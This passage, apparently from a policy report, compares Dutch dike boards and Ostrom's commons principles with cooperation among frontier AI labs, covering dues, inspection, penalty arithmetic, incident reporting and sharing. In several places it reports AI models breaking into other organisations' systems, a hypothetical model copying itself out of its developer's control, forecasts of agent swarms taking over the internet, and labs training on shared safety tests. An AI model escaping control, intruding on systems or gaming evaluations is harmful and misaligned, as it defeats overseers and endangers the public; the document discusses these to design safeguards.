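Anyone who owned land behind a dike belonged to the dike board, so the board never had to recruit. An AI body has to set its own boundaries. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, notes that this means deciding what the members hold in common and who they are. SAFA's planners had not settled the membership rules by late September, according to 李. The FMF has a clear boundary, but it covers six companies that chose to join and leaves out others that could cause a disaster. A law could require developers to join if they do a certain activity, such as training a model with more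 than a set amount of computing power, much as American law makes brokers join FINRA.

Proportional dues are among the easier features to transfer. Suppose a testing service costs $100 million a year and three labs have revenues of $60 billion, $30 billion and $10 billion. They could pay $60 million, $30 million and $10 million, and settle most disputes over shares using their audited accounts. But if the smallest lab pays its share and then lets a dangerous model escape, the larger labs' payments don't make up for that failure. Proportional dues therefore suit threat sharing and joint testing, but a common safety standard has to apply as strictly to small labs as to large ones.

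Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that preparing for accidents is expensive for whoever must slow down or keep staff on standby, while everyone benefits. He expects companies to resist such costs unless the rules seem fair and apply to their competitors too.

### Inspection

Unlike Rijnland's inspectors, METR and other outside assessors need an invitation from the labs. Seasonal visits are enough for a dike, which settles slowly, but a model can gain new abilities within a single training run. Inspections should therefore be tied to events, such as the start of a large training run, a model's first use inside the company and its public release.

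Inspectors may not need full access to an AI system. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) distinguishes between uncovering facts about a system and verifying its developer's existing claim about it. For example, an inspector might not have to learn how a model works to confirm that its training run used no more than a stated amount of computing power. The paper compares this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which rival countries could fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

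### What a penalty would have to cost

Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab saves $50 million by skipping a safety task and that inspectors catch one such case in four. Skipping stops being profitable when:

detection probability × penalty ≥ saving

0.25 × penalty ≥ $50 million

penalty ≥ $200 million

With a penalty of only $100 million, the lab would expect to pay $25 million and still come out $25 million ahead. Better inspection lowers the penalty required. A $100 million penalty would be enough if inspectors caught half of violations, but it would take $500 million if they caught one in ten.

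The minimum penalty is higher if skipping the task also gives the lab a competitive gain. If the lab can release its model early, and that lead is worth another $150 million, the penalty must be at least ($50 million + $150 million) ÷ 0.25 = $800 million.

Inspectors also make mistakes. If they wrongly accuse 2% of careful labs, being careful lowers the chance of a penalty by only 23 percentage points, so the required penalty rises from $200 million to about $217 million. Each careful lab would then lose an average of about $4.3 million per inspection, which is one reason to have a good appeals process.

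This arithmetic fits badly with graduated sanctions. If the first offence carries a $20 million fine, the lab expects to pay $5 million and keep $45 million. A smaller fine can be enough if being caught is itself damaging, as it probably was for Castellón's water thieves. If exposure costs a lab $120 million in lost business, an $80 million penalty makes up the rest. Light first penalties seem reasonable for late paperwork and honest mistakes, but a lab that deliberately hides a skipped task should face the full amount the first time.

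Few bodies, if any, could impose a $200 million penalty. SAFA has no announced power to punish anyone, and according to Stan it would operate without government oversight. Its members could write the penalty into a contract, but a lab might resign rather than pay, and American courts generally refuse to enforce contractual penalties far larger than the harm done. The European Commission comes closer. Under the EU's AI Act, it can fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue, which is $200 million for a company with revenue of about $6.7 billion. But it can punish only breaches of EU rules, so it could not fine a lab merely for breaking a promise to its rivals.

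Mengesha suggests bonds or insurance that a company would forfeit if it failed to act when its own declared trigger was met. If each lab deposited $200 million with a neutral party in advance, nobody would have to collect the money later. A large lab could afford this, but a start-up could not. Somebody independent would also still have to decide when a lab had failed to act.

The penalty could be a delayed release instead of a fine. If a new model would bring in $20 million a day, a ten-day delay would cost the lab as much as a $200 million fine and give it time to do the work it skipped. However, only a regulator could safely order the delay, since rivals who agreed to hold back one another's products would run into antitrust law.

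### Repairs and disputes

The dike reeve could have a neglected bank raised and charge its owner double the cost because any competent labourer could do the work. An outside assessor could likewise run a $5 million test that a lab had skipped and bill the lab $10 million. Repairing the model itself would be harder for an outsider because it takes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the lab's training methods and a great deal of computing power, and no lab wants a rival's engineers near these. Outsiders could still fix some faults that lie outside the model. For example, any competent engineer could have disconnected the shared contractor's test environment from the internet.

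Valencia's water court could rule on the spot because its judges were farmers and the question was often whether somebody had opened a gate out of turn. Labs would instead argue about whether a test result crossed a threshold, or whether an incident was serious enough to report. Agreed definitions would prevent some of these arguments. Mengesha cites the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard classification of nuclear incidents, which saves countries from arguing over terms during a crisis. Bucknall and colleagues propose a common definition of an "AI incident".

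A small panel with no members from the lab concerned could then apply the definitions. This is probably the easiest of the eight features to copy, since there are few leading labs and they deal with one another constantly. But the panel would lose Valencia's advantage of hearing every case in public, because some hearings would reveal weaknesses to attackers before the lab had fixed them.

### Honest reports and the backstop

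African governments reported more meningitis when a report could bring vaccine, and pilots reported more freely to NASA than to the agency that could ground them. A lab that reports an accident risks bad publicity and lawsuits, and gets little in return. Removing the lab's name from the report may not help much, because anyone who knows the FMF's six members might guess which of them a detailed report describes, whereas NASA can hide one pilot among thousands.

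A discount for prompt reporting would help. Using the earlier figures, a lab that hides a breach expects to pay 0.25 × $200 million = $50 million. If it would pay only $20 million after reporting itself, reporting costs less. But a lab could then skip a task on purpose, save $50 million, report the breach, pay the $20 million and keep $30 million. The discount would have to exclude deliberate breaches, as the pilots' scheme does, or require the lab to complete the task as well.

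The Dutch boards could function under fairly weak rulers because they had their own legal powers, which AI labs lack. In September OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters that the company would support bipartisan proposals on catastrophic risk, "whatever we can get through", but Claims Journal called the odds of any passing in 2026 slim. Congress had not created a federal backstop by early December, so the labs have room to organise but no authority to call on when a member refuses to comply.

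### Who responds when prevention fails

Rijnland could order a village to send men to a breach in the dike, but no one can order a lab to send its engineers to a rival. Mengesha argues that the labs' safety policies concentrate on prevention, through tests and limits on release, and neglect what companies and governments would do together after a failure. Suppose a model copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself. The developer, the cloud companies whose servers it occupies and the authorities might each have a plan, but they would not have discussed beforehand whose plan to follow.

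He proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority:

1. An independent panel writes scenarios of possible accidents and attacks.
2. Labs, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file a plan for what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit.
3. The registry compares the plans and looks for gaps and conflicts.
4. Drills and real incidents show where the scenarios need to change.

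Good plans could earn a company lighter regulation or access to public computing power. Mengesha still expects some resistance, because vagueness helps a company bargain with regulators and competitors. A conditional promise can also weaken safety. By his account, Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed the same capability threshold without them. That is a sensible response to a weakest-link problem, but if every lab adopted the same clause, one careless lab could allow all the others to lower their safeguards.

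Mengesha also hopes that seeing one another's plans would help labs cooperate when nobody knows where the danger begins. He cites Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment with uncertain thresholds, and attributes the collapse of cooperation there partly to players' doubts about what others would do. But in that game, an expensive chip cost its buyer more than it returned, whatever the others did, so publishing plans would not have been enough to sustain cooperation.

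### Ostrom's principles in AI research

Garrido-Merchán applies all eight of Ostrom's principles to five things AI depends on: data, computing power, models, knowledge and energy. He rates how far existing institutions have developed each principle on a four-point scale, which he describes as a map and not a measurement. Graduated sanctions are among the least developed. In federated learning, for example, where several organisations train one model without pooling their private data, the group can expel a member who misbehaves but has few milder options.

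Most of his examples are data cooperatives, public computing schemes and open models, whose participants are not racing one another. But one of his observations applies directly to the labs. Copying a test does not use it up, but the test loses its value once models have trained on its answers. Suppose four labs share 1,000 secret questions about dangerous behaviour. A lab that trains on them gets a better score but makes the test less informative for everyone. The questions are therefore a common-pool resource, like canal water, and rules like those for sharing canal water could protect them. The labs could limit who sees the questions, record each use and replace those that leak.

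*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies the principles inside companies, as rules that change incentives so that people and AI agents benefit from serving the company's aims. It draws on evolutionary theory, in which competition within a group may favour selfish members, while competition between groups often favours cooperative ones. For rival labs, this means that good rules spread only if the group that adopts them does better than those outside, as the group with sanctions did in the laboratory experiment. A pause would probably not spread this way, because the labs that paused would be unlikely to do better than those that didn't.

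### Where the comparison is weakest

Unlike the landholders, who didn't make the sea, AI developers build the systems they are defending against. But water board members could also create danger, as Rijnland's peat diggers did, and the board restricted them. AI developers can also reduce the danger at its source, which landholders couldn't do with the sea. This difference mainly affects who should pay and who should decide. Dues could rise with the risk a lab creates, and people outside the industry have a stronger claim to a say than people outside a dike had.

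Another problem is that labs and their researchers, unlike land, can move. But a lab needs customers, chips, electricity and data centres, and a law can attach duties to any of these. A researcher who moves to another large lab would still be under the same rules. Such laws work less well when a company trains a model abroad and uses it only internally, because there are then no local customers or data centres to regulate.

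A farmer can see that a dike is too low, while a dangerous flaw in a model may stay hidden. Corrosion in the lid of the Davis-Besse reactor was also hidden, but American nuclear plants still became more reliable under inspection. Inspectors can examine a lab's precautions even when they can't fully understand its models, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI. The chemical industry's disappointing experience with certification is a reason not to rely too much on such inspections.

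Floods also came often enough for people to learn from them, but the worst AI accident might happen only once. Mengesha argues that AI safety can't rely mainly on learning from experience, as nuclear safety and disease control have, because the harm could be too great and the time to respond too short. Amodei worries that even early policy measures are at least a year behind the technology. People can learn some lessons from smaller accidents, as they did from the break-ins of 2026, and others from drills. But frequent small events can make people complacent, as storm surges may have done in Zeeland before 1953.

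The hardest difference to overcome is that a lab may gain from a rival's delay, whereas a farmer couldn't ruin a neighbour's harvest by letting in the sea without flooding himself. A common rule removes much of the temptation by slowing everyone equally, as it does in Gan's model. But someone has to enforce the rule, and the labs lack a backstop to do so. This difference matters less for threat warnings, which delay nobody.

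Some AI safety methods also make models more useful, whereas skill at building dikes did not help a farmer grow more grain. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer, which makes the model safer and easier to sell. This gives a lab a commercial reason to do the work and another reason not to share it. Labs can avoid part of this problem by choosing carefully what they share.

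### What rivals can safely share

Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of joint safety research. It could advance dangerous AI capabilities generally, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give a hostile partner a chance to do damage. They then compare four areas of work.

| Area | Example | Main worries |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors may learn about a data centre's security, or a partner may build in a way to cheat |
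| Protocols | A common format for incident reports | A participant may steer the standard to its own advantage |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers for safety research | Partners may tamper with them or use them to build stronger models |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack | The test may reveal secrets or ways to get more out of a model |

They judge verification and protocols the easier areas for cooperation, without ruling out the others. Evaluations are harder to cooperate on because good testers try to bring out everything a model can do, and their methods can also improve its performance. For instance, asking models to "think step by step" helped testers measure their abilities but also improved performance on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products.

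In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of a lock that prevents people from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. An AI lab might similarly be able to share a method for containing AI agents with its rivals if it could describe the method without describing the model being contained.

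Bucknall and colleagues wrote about rival countries, whereas companies have other worries, such as revealing a launch date. They also compared the risks of cooperating in each area but not the benefits. For example, a common format for incident reports reveals almost no sensitive information, but it can't prevent accidents until labs use it to report incidents. By this risk ranking, OpenAI and Anthropic began with one of the riskier areas when they tested each other's models.

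### Is the threat real, and do the labs share it?

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay, President Trump wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity "is a HOAX". He argued that slowing down would give up America's lead over China, and that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that some of Trump's allies in Silicon Valley also believe somebody manufactured the alarm. Trump's adviser David Sacks blames a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks and his podcast co-hosts linked the latest warnings to the elections and to growing competition from open-source AI.

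Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. Altman agreed that labs should slow down and wanted the government's help with international coordination, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

This dispute is partly about facts and partly about forecasts. The companies themselves have confirmed that their models broke into other organisations' systems, so the danger of losing control of a model in a test is real. Whether a future model could take over the internet, or even destroy humanity, is a forecast, and Amodei's own range does not begin until March 2027. People who accept everything that happened in 2026 can still disagree widely about that forecast.

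The charge of bad faith is harder to judge. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, while Sacks suspects AI leaders are worried about competitors. These explanations conflict, because rules that ruined the big labs would be a poor way to protect them from open-source AI. The labs may well have mixed motives, but that doesn't make their warnings false. The government has also acted less dismissively than Trump's posts suggest. ABC News reports that the government temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, and Trump took credit for stopping the company from doing "potentially bad" things.

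Disagreement of this kind can ruin a common defence even if the doubters are wrong. In the earlier weakest-link example, each unit of protection was worth 2 and cost 1. A lab that sincerely believes disaster is only a quarter as likely as the others believe will value each unit at 0.5 and contribute nothing. If the defence depends on every lab, it will then fail.

Rivals can sometimes cooperate before they agree about the risks. Governments reached their first binding agreement on cholera by starting with one canal rather than by settling the science. AI developers could start with measures that sceptics also want, such as preventing the theft of models and keeping test agents out of other companies' computers. Nvidia signed the White House accord in September, which includes safety audits, although its chief executive, Jensen Huang, thinks people exaggerate the risks.

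### The developers left outside

Leaving out open-weight developers, who let anyone download their models, weakens a common standard much more than a threat-sharing service, which loses some warnings but still benefits its members. Once people have downloaded a model, they can remove its safeguards, and its developer can't recall it. Fines and repairs after release come too late, so an outside body would have to inspect the model beforehand.

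Open development can have rules. Garrido-Merchán describes BLOOM, a large language model that an open scientific collaboration trained on a public supercomputer and released under a "Responsible AI License". A licence won't stop someone determined to ignore it, but the project shows that open developers can organise themselves and accept conditions. They would have more reason to accept SAFA's conditions if they helped to write them. If three closed labs set the threshold and later apply it to open models, Sacks's suspicion that safety is a cover for fighting competitors will look more plausible.

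If a pause leaves out Chinese developers, its members will eventually lose their lead. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an excluded developer is six months behind. If it kept up its speed, the members would still be two months ahead after a four-month pause, but three months behind after a nine-month one. The outsider might slow down, since a follower that learns partly from the leaders' models has less to copy once they stop. Either way, a short pause may be possible without China, but a long one probably is not.

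The labs' leaders have not made it easy to bring Chinese developers in. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in January Amodei argued against giving China "a giant boost to their AI industry" while it was behind in making advanced chips, though he also called for guardrails for everyone. A government can restrict a rival's supplies and still negotiate with it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons.

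Cooperation could build on existing commitments and research ties. Bucknall and colleagues note that 17 Chinese companies had signed voluntary AI safety commitments by the end of 2024. They also found that American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other two countries, and that China has been the leading foreign source of co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017. In November 2024 the two governments agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. None of this amounts to a pause, but even before the governments agree on any limit, researchers from both countries could develop methods for verifying computing use.
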